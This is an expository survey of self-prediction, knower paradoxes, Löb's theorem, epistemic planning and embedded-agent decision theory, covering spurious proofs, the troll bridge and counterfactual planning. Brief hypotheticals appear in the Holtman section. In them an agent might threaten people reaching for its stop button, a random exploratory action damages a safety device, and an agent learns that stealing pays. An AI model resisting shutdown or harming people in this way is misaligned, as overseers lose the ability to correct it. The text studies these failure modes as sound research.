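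When either of two answers would be correct if announced, evidence doesn't settle which one to announce. Ismael imagines asking a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "yes". It can display "yes" or "no" and will be right either way. She thinks deciding is similar. You may not do what you decide to do, but whatever you decide, it is true that you decide it. You can therefore pick the answer whose effects you prefer without risking a false belief about your decision.

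### Odds on one's own choice

It may seem pointless to predict a choice that you will settle by making it. The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction." In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that while you are choosing, you do not give any of your options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that you give them no probabilities at all. Most of its defenders apply it only to the choice you are making now, and allow you to predict what you will choose next week.

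Part of the appeal of the claim that nobody can both predict and decide the same choice is that predicting and deciding are different ways of arriving at a view of your future. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives the example of a volunteer in a psychology experiment whose thoughts neuroscientists can control through a chip in the brain. When the neuroscientists say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, the volunteer believes them and predicts a walk on that evidence. Someone who decides to go for a walk also expects one, but because of reasons for walking. The example shows that a prediction is not a decision, but it doesn't show that nobody can have both.

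Wolfgang Spohn (1977) offered a more exact argument, which starts from the common idea that a probability is a betting rate. If you think 7 is a fair price for a bet that returns 10, your probability of winning is 7/10. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth 4 units more to you. Someone offers a bet that costs 10 and returns 15 if you choose red. You should accept and drink red, because you gain 5 from the bet and lose only 4 on the wine. If the bet costs 4 and returns 6, you should refuse, because you would gain only 2 from it. Both bets have the same rate, 2/3, but you accept one and refuse the other. Your decision depends only on the size of the gain, so you have no fair betting rate for red and, on this view, no probability of choosing it.

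*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose you prefer white, and someone offers a bet that returns 10 if you choose it. You can buy the bet and choose white, so you gain at any price below 10 and break even at 10. Your betting rate for white is therefore 1. If that rate is your probability, you are certain that you will choose white, and Levi holds that an option you are certain you won't choose is not open to you. That leaves only white, the option you ought to choose, so principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that you have a probability for your choice. He doesn't claim that having one is contradictory, since you could have one that you didn't use to calculate expected values, but he thinks it would be useless.

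Spohn had also argued that such probabilities are useless. You choose the option you like best, however likely you were to choose it, so no one could infer the probability from your choices or preferences. Itzhak Gilboa, another defender of the thesis, presents it mainly as advice about models, which he thinks should not give a rational agent probabilities for its own options.

### Are probabilities betting odds?

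Rabinowicz accepts that you cannot have an ordinary betting rate for an option you are considering, because the offer of a bet gives you a new reason to choose it. He thinks this shows that some probabilities are not betting rates. Hájek gives a good example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it, because he imagines himself still awake at 5 a.m., trying to sleep. The bet would change his chances of sleeping, but that doesn't mean he had no opinion about them before.

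Rabinowicz also describes a wager that need not interfere with the choice. You commit yourself to a bet on red at a stated price, but the other party decides whether you buy or sell it, and you have no idea which they will choose. The commitment therefore gives you no extra reason to choose red or avoid it. Suppose your probability for red is 0.7 and the bet returns 10 if you choose red. At a price of 7, you expect to break even whether you buy or sell. At 6, you would expect to lose 1 if you sold, and at 8 you would expect to lose 1 if you bought. If you judge the commitment by whichever of the two is worse for you, you accept it only at 7, which reveals your probability. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party will do, so this is hardly a practical way to measure anything, but it does show that a probability for your own choice can have some connection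 with betting.

His objection to Levi is that you may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if he might not change lanes. Similarly, paying the full 10 for a bet on white makes sense only if you are sure to choose white. Levi replies that you choose the wine and the bet together, so you have no doubt about the wine. This reply seems fair on its own terms, but it makes the bet part of the choice, so the bet can hardly measure how likely you thought the choice was before anyone offered the bet.

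Hájek rejects other steps in Levi's argument. A rational person need not be certain of choosing rationally, and someone who is certain may still need time to work out which choice is the rational one. Until then, the other options are still possible as far as that person knows. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent would see the answer at once, but such an agent would have no need to deliberate, so the thesis would not apply to it.

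Hájek also argues that the strong thesis extends to matters nobody is deliberating about. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. A probability that she will worry would also be a probability that he will go to Iraq, so the thesis rules it out. If he has a twin who will choose exactly as he does, he cannot have a probability for the twin's choice either. The same would be true of the robots at the doorway, because each has a record of how often robots of its model go, and if it applies the record to its copy, it has in effect applied it to itself. A defender could accept this, but would then have to say that a robot that starts to deliberate must give up a well-supported estimate of what another robot will do, although it has learned nothing new.

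James Joyce, whose view Hájek reports, thinks that the person deciding has better evidence than anyone else, because an intention is itself evidence about what that person will do. Joyce also answers the worry that people might treat the probability of an action as a reason for it, as in "I will probably have the red, so I should". In the usual theories, the expected value of an action A is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of

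(probability of the state, given A) × (value of doing A in that state).

The probability of A itself does not appear, so you can assign a probability to choosing red without letting it influence your choice.

That answers the worry but seems to support Spohn's complaint that the probability is useless. Rabinowicz replies that it can save effort, since you need not spend long on an unattractive option that you will almost certainly reject. Such probabilities also help describe how people change their minds. In an old story, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, who predicts people well, will be waiting in the city where he expects the man to go. The more the man leans towards Aleppo, the more likely Death is to be there, and the better Damascus looks. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, which Hájek cites, the man keeps raising the probability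 of whichever option looks better. If the two cities are otherwise alike, he can settle only when he gives each a probability of one half, where neither looks better. This is a fixed point, and it can't be stated without probabilities for his own options.

Some of the disagreement is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) finds that the thesis is true if a degree of belief is by definition a disposition to act, as in Frank Ramsey's account, but false if one extends that account slightly. Vavova, commenting on Hájek, describes the thesis as the claim that it is irrational to take predictions of your own choice into account while deliberating. Someone could accept that claim and still have such a prediction, since the claim is only about using it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) concludes that the usual arguments do not justify a complete ban on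 using these predictions, although the standards you would meet if you were fully rational and strong-willed still matter when you expect to fall short of them.

### Bob and the prediction machine

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* by Amanda Askell describes a case where a prediction does influence the choice. Researchers have a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy. Their new subject, Bob, is a rebel. If he learns that the machine gives an action a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then ask it what he will do if they show him its prediction.

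Letting the machine answer with a probability doesn't help. If it says 50%, Bob will certainly not act, and if it says 49%, he certainly will. His behaviour jumps at 50%, like the turnout that jumped at 55%, so there is no fixed point. (There would be one if Bob tossed a fair coin on hearing "50%".) The assumptions that the machine is always accurate, that Bob always rebels, and that the researchers can bring Bob and the machine together are in conflict. Askell suggests that we may have to give up the first, and that this shouldn't be very worrying, since it fails where the prediction affects the outcome.

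She points out that Bob could also be the machine. Suppose he is good at predicting his own actions and enjoys doing the opposite of what he predicts. This connects the two disputes, because the probability he gives his own action is also a prediction revealed to a contrary chooser. Joyce's reply doesn't help here. The probability of an action drops out of the usual formula, but Bob values proving his predictions wrong, so the value he puts on the outcome depends on that probability. It doesn't seem irrational for him to take the probability into account, and if he does, he cannot have an accurate one and still act on it as he wishes.

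Bob's case doesn't support the strong thesis for people in general. Hájek can be 70% confident that he will choose red, and that confidence may be accurate, because he has no wish to prove himself wrong. Bob can't rebel against every prediction of his own either. Between forming an intention and acting on it, he may be unable to avoid correctly predicting what he is about to do. If so, his rebellion fails, as Askell notes.

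## Why can reasoning about one's own beliefs end in contradiction?

Askell's rebel gets into difficulty because he acts against his own predictions. A planner can also contradict itself before it acts, if its world model is a set of sentences and some of them are about what it knows. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) explains how this happens, using the example of a robot that stacks blocks.

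The robot's world model lists the positions of three blocks:

K On(black, floor)
K On(dotted, black)
K On(white, floor)

Here K means "the robot knows that". Somebody then adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. None of the robot's sentences mentions a striped block, so it ought to ask where the block is. But first it has to notice that it doesn't know, which takes sentences about its own knowledge. One of them is

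K ¬K On(striped, white),

where ¬ means "not". In words, the robot knows that it does not know the striped block to be on the white one.

### What a knowledge predicate adds

Logicians treat K in two ways. A modal operator attaches to a sentence and makes a longer one, as "not" does. A predicate describes a thing, as "is red" does, and here the thing is a sentence, which the robot refers to by a name or code number. An operator is enough to express that the robot doesn't know whether the striped block is on the floor. A predicate also lets the robot generalise about sentences, because it can apply K to a variable x that stands for any sentence. For example,

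∀x (K_Sue x → K_Bill x)

means that for every sentence x, if Sue knows x then Bill knows x.

In Bolander's example, a program called Ole sends two others, Bill and Sue, to collect information about cool jazz on the internet. Their reports show that Bill has been everywhere Sue has, so Ole infers that Bill knows at least as much about the subject. Ole can then question Bill alone and give Sue another task. If knowledge were expressed with an ordinary operator instead of a predicate, Ole's designer would have to add a new operator for "knows at least as much as". A robot also needs the predicate to express that some of its beliefs are false, or that it knows nothing about the striped block.

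Operators have another drawback. In the standard account, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it considers possible, so it knows every sentence logically equivalent to one it knows, even if the equivalence is very hard to prove. If a predicate is used instead, the robot need not know all of these equivalent sentences.

A robot can contradict itself by recording that it knows nothing about a striped block. Suppose a sentence is about the block if it contains the block's name, and let φ be "the robot knows no sentence about the striped block". If the robot knows φ, then φ is true. But φ contains the block's name, so the robot does know a sentence about the block, and φ is false. Bolander compares this to saying "I know only two things about Malaysia", which seems to be a third thing the speaker knows about it.

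### The knower paradox

The best-known paradox of this kind is the liar, "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a similar paradox about knowledge. Let S be the sentence "The robot does not know S."

1. Suppose the robot knows S.
2. Nobody can know something false, so S is true.
3. S means that the robot does not know S, so the robot does not know S.
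4. This contradicts the supposition, so the robot does not know S.
5. The conclusion of step 4 is S itself, so S is true.
6. The robot can follow this argument as well as we can, so it knows S.

Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other. A second robot could know S without any trouble, because S is only about the first.

It would be no help to ban phrases such as "this sentence". A robot that can do basic arithmetic can give every sentence a code number and treat K as a property of numbers. The trick behind the self-printing program then produces a sentence β for which arithmetic proves

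β ↔ ¬Kβ,

meaning that β is true exactly when the robot does not know β. Logicians call this result the diagonal lemma. It works for any property that the robot's language can express, so a robot with a knowledge predicate and some arithmetic can always form its own version of S.

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If such a robot derived a contradiction, it could prove that the striped block is on the floor and also that it isn't, and its world model would be useless for planning.

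### Which assumptions clash?

The argument about S relied on assumptions about knowledge that seem reasonable. Montague showed in 1963 that four of them together are inconsistent, and Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a similar problem arises if K means belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. Bolander gives simplified versions of both theorems and adds one of his own. This table shows which assumptions each theorem uses.

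| Assumption | In symbols | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: what the robot knows is true | Kφ → φ | yes | | |
| Trust: the robot knows that what it knows is true | K(Kφ → φ) | yes | yes | |
| Arithmetic: the robot knows the theorems of basic arithmetic | Kφ, if φ is a theorem | yes | yes | yes |
| Inference: the robot can apply the "if–then" sentences it knows | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | yes | yes | yes |
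| Consistency: the robot never knows both a sentence and its negation | ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ) | | yes | yes |
| Awareness of knowledge: the robot knows what it knows | Kφ → KKφ | | yes | yes |
| Awareness of ignorance: the robot knows what it does not know | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | | | yes |

Montague's contradiction takes five steps:

1. β ↔ ¬Kβ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Kβ → β, by truth.
3. ¬Kβ, because if the robot knew β, β would be true, and then by step 1 the robot would not know it.
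4. K¬Kβ. The robot knows step 1 by arithmetic and step 2 by trust, so by inference it knows step 3 too.
5. Kβ, because the robot knows ¬Kβ and knows that β follows from it.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other.

In Thomason's theorem, K means "the robot believes". Steps 4 and 5 do not depend on truth, so the robot still believes both ¬Kβ and β. By awareness of knowledge, it also believes Kβ. It therefore believes both Kβ and ¬Kβ, which violates consistency.

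Bolander's theorem also drops trust. If the robot believed β, it would believe ¬Kβ by step 1 and Kβ by awareness of knowledge. Consistency rules this out, so the robot does not believe β. It then believes ¬Kβ by awareness of ignorance, and therefore believes β, which is a contradiction. Under these assumptions, therefore, no robot can have full insight into its own beliefs, even if those beliefs need not be true.

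The assumptions are idealised, since no real robot knows every theorem of arithmetic. But each proof uses only a few instances of the assumptions, so a robot with modest reasoning powers could go through the same steps.

### Löb's theorem

Trust may look like the least demanding assumption in the table, since a robot that believes something can hardly regard it as false. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that shows how much it demands when "believes" means "can prove". Write □P for "P is provable" in some formal system of the usual kind, one that includes basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that

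if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The proof needs three facts about provability. If the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, because it can check the proof. It proves that whenever A → B and A are provable, so is B. And it proves □A → □□A for every A. By the diagonal lemma, there is also a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P":

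L ↔ (□L → P).

Now suppose the system proves □P → P, and argue inside the system:

1. Suppose □L.
2. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, that conditional is provable too: □(□L → P).
3. From □L we also get □□L.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □P.
5. We assumed □P → P, so P.
6. Steps 1 to 5 prove □L → P, which is equivalent to L. The system therefore proves L.
7. Since the system proves L, it proves □L.
8. Steps 6 and 7 give P.

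A consistent system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it proves anyway. For example, P could be 0 = 1. If a system proved that it never proves 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's theorem about consistency, which Popper used in his argument about prediction.

Thomason's assumptions have a similar effect. If we drop consistency and keep the other four, the robot still believes both Kβ and ¬Kβ, so by inference it believes every sentence.

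Self-reference does not always lead to contradiction. A sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable" resembles the liar with the "not" removed, but its truth can be settled. The system proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H, and H is true. Löb's theorem also matters for agents that choose by proving things about their own actions, and for programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

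### What Ann believes that Bob assumes

All these paradoxes involve an agent reasoning about itself. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found one that arises when two players reason about each other:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

In *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016), an assumption is a player's strongest belief. If Bob assumes something about Ann's state of mind, he thinks she could be in any state of mind that fits it, but no other. His assumption is wrong if it rules out Ann's actual state of mind.

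Let D stand for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". The sentence then becomes "Ann believes that Bob assumes D". Suppose this sentence is true, and that Ann considers at least one state of mind possible for Bob. Is D true?

If it does, Ann's state of mind fits D. In every possibility she considers, Bob allows for all the states that fit D, so he allows for hers and his assumption is right. She therefore doesn't believe it is wrong, and D fails.

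If D fails, then in at least one possibility that Ann considers, Bob's assumption is right and allows for her actual state of mind. But in that possibility his assumption allows only for states in which D holds, so D holds.

Each answer implies the other, so Ann cannot have such a state of mind. The argument works only if Bob "assumes" D. If he merely "believed" D, he might consider possible only some of the states that fit it, and Ann's might not be among them.

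The paradox matters in game theory, where theorists may want a model of a game to include every state of mind the players could have. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model contains a state for every assumption that can be expressed in the model's own first-order language, which includes "and", "not" and "for every". But they found complete models for a language without negation, which cannot express D.

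Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, show that the Brandenburger-Keisler argument is a two-person form of the diagonal argument behind Russell's paradox of the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. It also works for belief chains of any length, such as Ann believing that Carol believes that Bob assumes something. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) treats the sentence used in the argument as an example of a formula that an agent cannot believe. A more familiar example is "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which may be true of you even though you can't consistently believe it.

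A planner can reach a contradiction indirectly, by modeling another agent's beliefs about it. Keeping sentences about the planner out of its own world model is therefore not enough to prevent contradictions.

### Limiting what the axioms cover

One remedy keeps the knowledge predicate and all the assumptions but applies the assumptions only to safe sentences. The robot can still form β, but it has no axioms for reasoning about it. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that both Montague's and Thomason's assumptions are consistent if they cover only "regular" sentences, in which K never applies to a variable. Unfortunately, an operator could express those sentences anyway. The robot can reason about whether the striped block is on the floor, but not about whether Bill knows everything Sue knows.

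Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result in 1998 to sentences that generalise about beliefs, such as "the system says only what it believes". They added a predicate that picks out the sentences being generalised about. Bolander objects that their axioms allow this predicate to pick out no sentences. The generalisations would then be trivially true, and the new theorem would follow almost immediately from the old one. He accepts that Morreau and Kraus did not intend this.

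Bolander draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each sentence to every sentence it refers to. For instance, K¬K On(black, dotted) leads to ¬K On(black, dotted), then to K On(black, dotted), and finally to On(black, dotted), where the path ends. A sentence that begins "for every x" has an arrow to each of its instances. If the arrows lead from a sentence back to itself, the sentence is self-referential, as β is.

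A contradiction can arise even when no chain of references forms a cycle. *Self-reference and Logic* (Bolander, 2005) describes an example due to Stephen Yablo. It is an endless list of sentences, each meaning "all the later sentences are false". There is no cycle, because each sentence refers only to later ones. If any sentence were true, all the later ones would be false. But then the next sentence would also be true, because everything after it would be false. So no sentence on the list can be true, but if they are all false, each of them is true. Bolander's consistency proofs therefore rule out endless paths of reference as well as cycles.

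His strongest theorem lets the robot generalise about knowledge as long as each generalisation covers only regular sentences. This repairs the sentence about the striped block. The robot can record that it knows no simple fact about the block, such as "the striped block is on the floor" or its negation. The restriction to simple facts matters because the robot does know that the block is either on the floor or not.

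Under this restriction, the robot can use the axioms to reason about "I have no contradictory regular beliefs", but not about "I have no contradictory beliefs". There is also no obvious best place to set the limit. Bolander reports that widening the class of sentences these generalisations cover, even modestly, makes the theorem fail. Vann McGee had shown in 1992 that no program can list a largest possible consistent set of such axioms.

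### Sorting knowledge into levels

The more common remedy is to go back to modal operators. Each use of K adds a level, from knowledge about blocks to knowledge about that knowledge, and so on. A sentence containing K is always longer than the sentence K applies to, so no sentence in an ordinary modal language can be about itself. But Bolander notes in his thesis that operators lead to the same contradictions once the language can encode sentences and substitute one into another.

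Bolander defended the predicate in 2003, but he had come to prefer operators by 2014, when Muehlhauser interviewed him for *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*. He preferred them because they avoid the paradoxes and often need less computation. He also thought that levels resemble human reasoning. In a false-belief task, a child might watch Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Someone then moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. According to Bolander, children master knowledge about knowledge at around 4 and the next level at 7 or 8, and even adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth level.

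This is good evidence that people can manage socially with only a few levels, but weaker evidence that their minds keep the levels apart, because limited memory could produce the same pattern. Bolander's example of a problem beyond a fixed limit is the muddy children puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks which of them know that they are muddy. If there are ten muddy children, they all answer at the tenth question, after reasoning about one another to ten levels. A child limited to four levels could not do this. But an adult who has seen the pattern can solve the puzzle for a hundred children without imagining a hundred levels, by reasoning about all the levels at once. Operators make this sort of generalisation difficult.

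### Letting an argument take time

The knower paradox treats knowledge as timeless, but a real robot needs time to work through the argument. *Diasynchronic Logic*, by Brody and Perlis, builds on active logic, in which each inference takes one time step. If the robot holds p, p → q and q → r at step 0, it has q at step 1 and r only at step 2. If it finds a contradiction, it records this at the next step and can deal with the contradiction before it affects everything else.

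Their new logic also lets a single sentence take several steps, so the robot can observe the sentence while producing it. The robot can then produce some sentences that refer to themselves without contradiction. For example, to say how many words its sentence has, the robot begins "This sentence has" before it knows the number. It leaves a placeholder, decides how the sentence will end, counts the words, and fills in "5". Similarly, a robot counting people as they enter a room can notice that the thought is taking too long and settle for "at least 11".

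Keeping track of time would also prevent a contradiction in one version of the knower sentence. Suppose S means "the robot does not know S at step 10". The robot can prove S at step 11 without contradiction, because S is about an earlier step. But if S means "the robot never knows S", the original argument again leads to a contradiction, which the robot has to notice and contain. Brody and Perlis expect their logic to be neither sound nor complete, so the robot may draw false conclusions from true premises and miss conclusions that do follow. They had not yet built a robot that uses the logic.

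### Planning what others will know

Researchers who chose operators could turn to plans meant to change what agents know. In epistemic planning, a goal might be that Ann knows where the striped block is and Bob doesn't know that she knows. An action might be to whisper to Ann. Each action has a precondition that must hold before anyone can carry it out. Some actions, such as moving a block, also change the facts. The question is whether any sequence of available actions reaches the goal.

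Levels keep contradictions out of this kind of planning, but they don't guarantee that the planner will find an answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that the problem is undecidable with just two agents, even if no action changes the facts, so no program can correctly answer every such problem. If no precondition mentions knowledge, the problem becomes decidable, though it can take an enormous amount of computation. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) extends this decidability result to a richer language that can generalise about objects and agents. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) lists planning with several agents as undecidable under the standard logics of knowledge, but gives a more restrictive logic under which it is decidable.

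*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that the problem is undecidable for two or more agents, even under two restrictions. Actions change only what agents know, and preconditions can mention what an agent knows, as in "Bob doesn't know where the block is", but not what an agent knows about knowledge. For a single agent, the problem is decidable if the agent always knows what it does not know, the ability that the block-stacking robot needed. Without that ability, it is undecidable under several standard logics.

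The proof turns a puzzle about tiles into a planning problem. Each tile has one string of digits on top and another below, and the task is to lay tiles in a row, using each as often as you like, until the top and bottom rows match. For example, a tile with 1 over 10 followed by a tile with 01 over 1 gives 101 in both rows. Emil Post proved that no program can determine, for every set of tiles, whether a match exists. In Achilleos's construction, the first part of a plan lays tiles by building two chains of possibilities, in which the agent considers it possible that it considers something possible, and so on. The rest of the plan removes matching digits from the ends of the chains, and the plan succeeds if nothing is left.

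Each action goes only one level deep, but a plan can build up any number of levels and use them as memory. A planner can ensure that it finishes by considering only plans of, say, twenty actions or fewer, but if none of those works, a longer plan still might.

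## What goes wrong when an agent proves things about its own choices?

An agent that searches for proofs about its own choices can find a valid proof that leads it to take the worse option.

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters to explain why an agent might need such proofs. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to scores and pick the presses that score highest. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, and it may contain copies of her. They call agents like Emmy embedded.

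The best-known theoretical model of a general-purpose agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is separate from its environment. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so none of those environments contains it.

Emmy takes only one action, and which one she takes is just another fact about her world. If she knows that fact, she has trouble working out what the other actions are worth. Suppose she uses probabilities and is certain that she won't do A. The probability of a result B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is now 0/0 and therefore undefined. If she uses logic instead, she gets an answer, but it may be absurd.

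### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of the universe, which simply hands over the bill the agent chooses. In outline, the two programs are:

```
def agent():
    search all proofs up to some length for one that shows
        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then universe() = y",
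        where x is greater than y
    if there is one: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

def universe():
    return agent()
```

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. Each program can refer to the other's text using the same trick that lets a program print its own text. The agent takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 is worth more. Such a proof looks impossible, so we would expect the agent to take the $10.

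The problem comes from how classical logic defines "if". The sentence "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. When the agent takes the $5, the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is therefore true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. In everyday speech we would call that sentence false, because we would take it to describe what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, which the logical "if" does not describe.

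Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose the agent's formal system proves P.
2. The agent finds the proof and, because 5 is greater than 0, takes the $5.
3. The universe hands over $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
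6. Steps 1 to 5 need only the text of two short programs, so the system can go through them too. It proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent then finds this proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call it a spurious proof. The proof contains no error and its conclusion is true, but the agent's rule for choosing is mistaken because it treats a true conditional about the $10 as a measure of what the $10 is worth.

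A longer proof search can make the agent choose worse. If the search is too short to reach the spurious proof, the agent takes the $10 by default, but if the search is long enough, it always takes the $5. Experience doesn't correct this, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees anything that conflicts with P.

A proof can only make this program take the $5, but a less biased agent can also go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant consider one that searches through proofs, shortest first, until it finds one that establishes what both bills are worth, then takes the more valuable bill. With this simple universe it takes the $10, because the legitimate proof is very short. But replacing the universe with a more complicated program that does the same thing makes the legitimate proof longer. The spurious proof barely gets longer, because it bypasses the complications, so the agent may find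 it first.

### Acting against the proof

The spurious proof works only if the agent can become sure that it won't take the $10. Its designers could prevent this by having the program first search for a proof that the agent won't take some option, and take that option if it finds one. This is sometimes called playing chicken with the universe. Like Askell's Bob, the agent is then a rebel, but it rebels only against proofs about its own choices.

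If the formal system proves only truths, the agent never has to carry out its threat, because any proof that triggered the rule would be false. The threat still blocks the argument above. Suppose again that P is provable. The universe's program shows that taking the $10 yields 10, and P has it yielding 0, so the system can prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The new rule then makes the agent take it, which makes P false. Step 5 no longer follows, and Löb's theorem has nothing to work on. The agent is left with the honest proof and takes the $10. (The search for proofs of "I won't" has to go somewhat further than the search for payoffs, or the agent might find P and miss its consequence.)

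*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an agent that goes along with proofs about its own actions is vulnerable to spurious proofs, while one prepared to defy them is vulnerable to "troll bridge" problems. In a simple version, the agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying put. A troll will blow up the bridge, making the agent lose 10, but only if the agent crosses and its formal system is inconsistent. The system is in fact consistent, so crossing is safe.

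Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it loses 10", and suppose that Q is provable and the agent crosses. Then the agent must have found either a proof that it wouldn't cross, and done the opposite, or a proof that crossing pays better than staying. The second proof, combined with Q, gives crossing two different payoffs, which implies that the agent doesn't cross. In both cases the system has proved that the agent stays. But it can also prove that the agent crosses, by tracing the program, so it is inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and Q is true. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves Q, and the agent stays off a safe bridge.

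The troll bridge is a contrived example, but the agent's mistake is a natural one. It treats its own crossing as a sign that its reasoning has broken down, and then avoids crossing because of what a breakdown would bring. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same mistake in an example that doesn't involve formal logic. An agent is confident that it always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines that it has been damaged and that harm will follow, so it goes left, even though the right path may be better.

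### Forcing the agent to explore

The cosmic ray example also shows why making the agent a little unsure of itself isn't enough. Uncertainty avoids the division by zero, since the agent gives every action some probability, but its expectations about the unlikely actions may still not be sensible. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still make the spurious argument for the case in which it does.

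A more active remedy is for the agent to occasionally take each action at random. If it faces many similar choices, it will sometimes take the $10 and find that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to do this, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a version of playing chicken in which the agent takes a different action if it assigns too high a probability to the one it expects to take, instead of if it proves that it will take it.

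By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a matter of policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would never steal, and is an excellent judge of character or has read the agent's program. If the agent steals on a rare random impulse, it may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted the theft or regards it as a one-off. The agent then concludes that stealing is worthwhile. But if it makes stealing its normal policy, the interviewer will see that and won't hire it.

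The remedy seems good enough for choosing between bills, where nothing else predicts the agent. It fails when something in the environment, such as a copy of the agent, responds to the agent's policy and not just to its actions.

### Planning without a self-model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids the problem by keeping the self-model separate from the planner. His agent records every situation it has been in, what it did and what happened next. From this record it learns a function that predicts the next situation from the present one and an action. It then builds what Holtman calls a planning world, in which the action is a free choice. The agent works out which choices would earn the most reward there and makes those choices in the real world.

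The agent could also learn to predict itself from the record, since every entry shows what it did in some situation. Holtman allows for such a self-model, but none of his agents uses one to build its planning world. If one of his agents faces the two bills, it has learned that taking the $10 yields $10. Its planning world contains no fact about which bill it will take, so no false "if" can mislead it. In effect, this is McCarthy's method of disconnecting the agent's output, applied to machine learning.

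This seems the best of the three repairs for an agent with a clear boundary. But Demski and Garrabrant would say that the designer has already solved most of the problem by separating the agent from the world, whereas Emmy has to make that separation herself. The agent also still needs experience of each action. Holtman describes a version that explores at random, and lists a random action that damages a safety device among its possible failures.

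Holtman deliberately uses a planning world that misrepresents the agent. He gives one agent a stop button that works in reality but has no effect in its planning world. The agent has no direct reason to stop people from pressing the button, because it calculates that it would keep working anyway. It may still have indirect reasons, for example if it plans to threaten people and they would respond by reaching for the button. But such an agent plans badly around its own interruptions. It could start a job that is dangerous to leave half finished just as somebody walks over to switch it off.

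It would also plan badly when it met an exact copy of itself at the doorway, because it would treat the copy's choice as independent of its own, as in McCarthy's definition of "can".

### Why a careful agent rejects a safe successor

A planner with long-term goals has to rely on later versions of itself to finish what it starts, and it can't work out in advance everything they will do. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to driving in an unfamiliar city, where you plan the route beforehand but leave the details to your future self.

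Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), study an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but unreliable component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, but otherwise takes the default.

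The agent's designers can easily convince themselves that it is safe. They can reason that it either takes the default action or one it has proved to be at least as good, and that since the formal system proves only truths, the agent never does worse than the default.

Now suppose the suggestion is that the agent should replace itself with a successor that has a better source of suggestions but checks them in exactly the same way, using the same formal system. The agent needs a proof that this is safe, so it tries the designers' argument:

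1. The successor's program shows that it will either take the default or take an action that the system proves to be at least as good.
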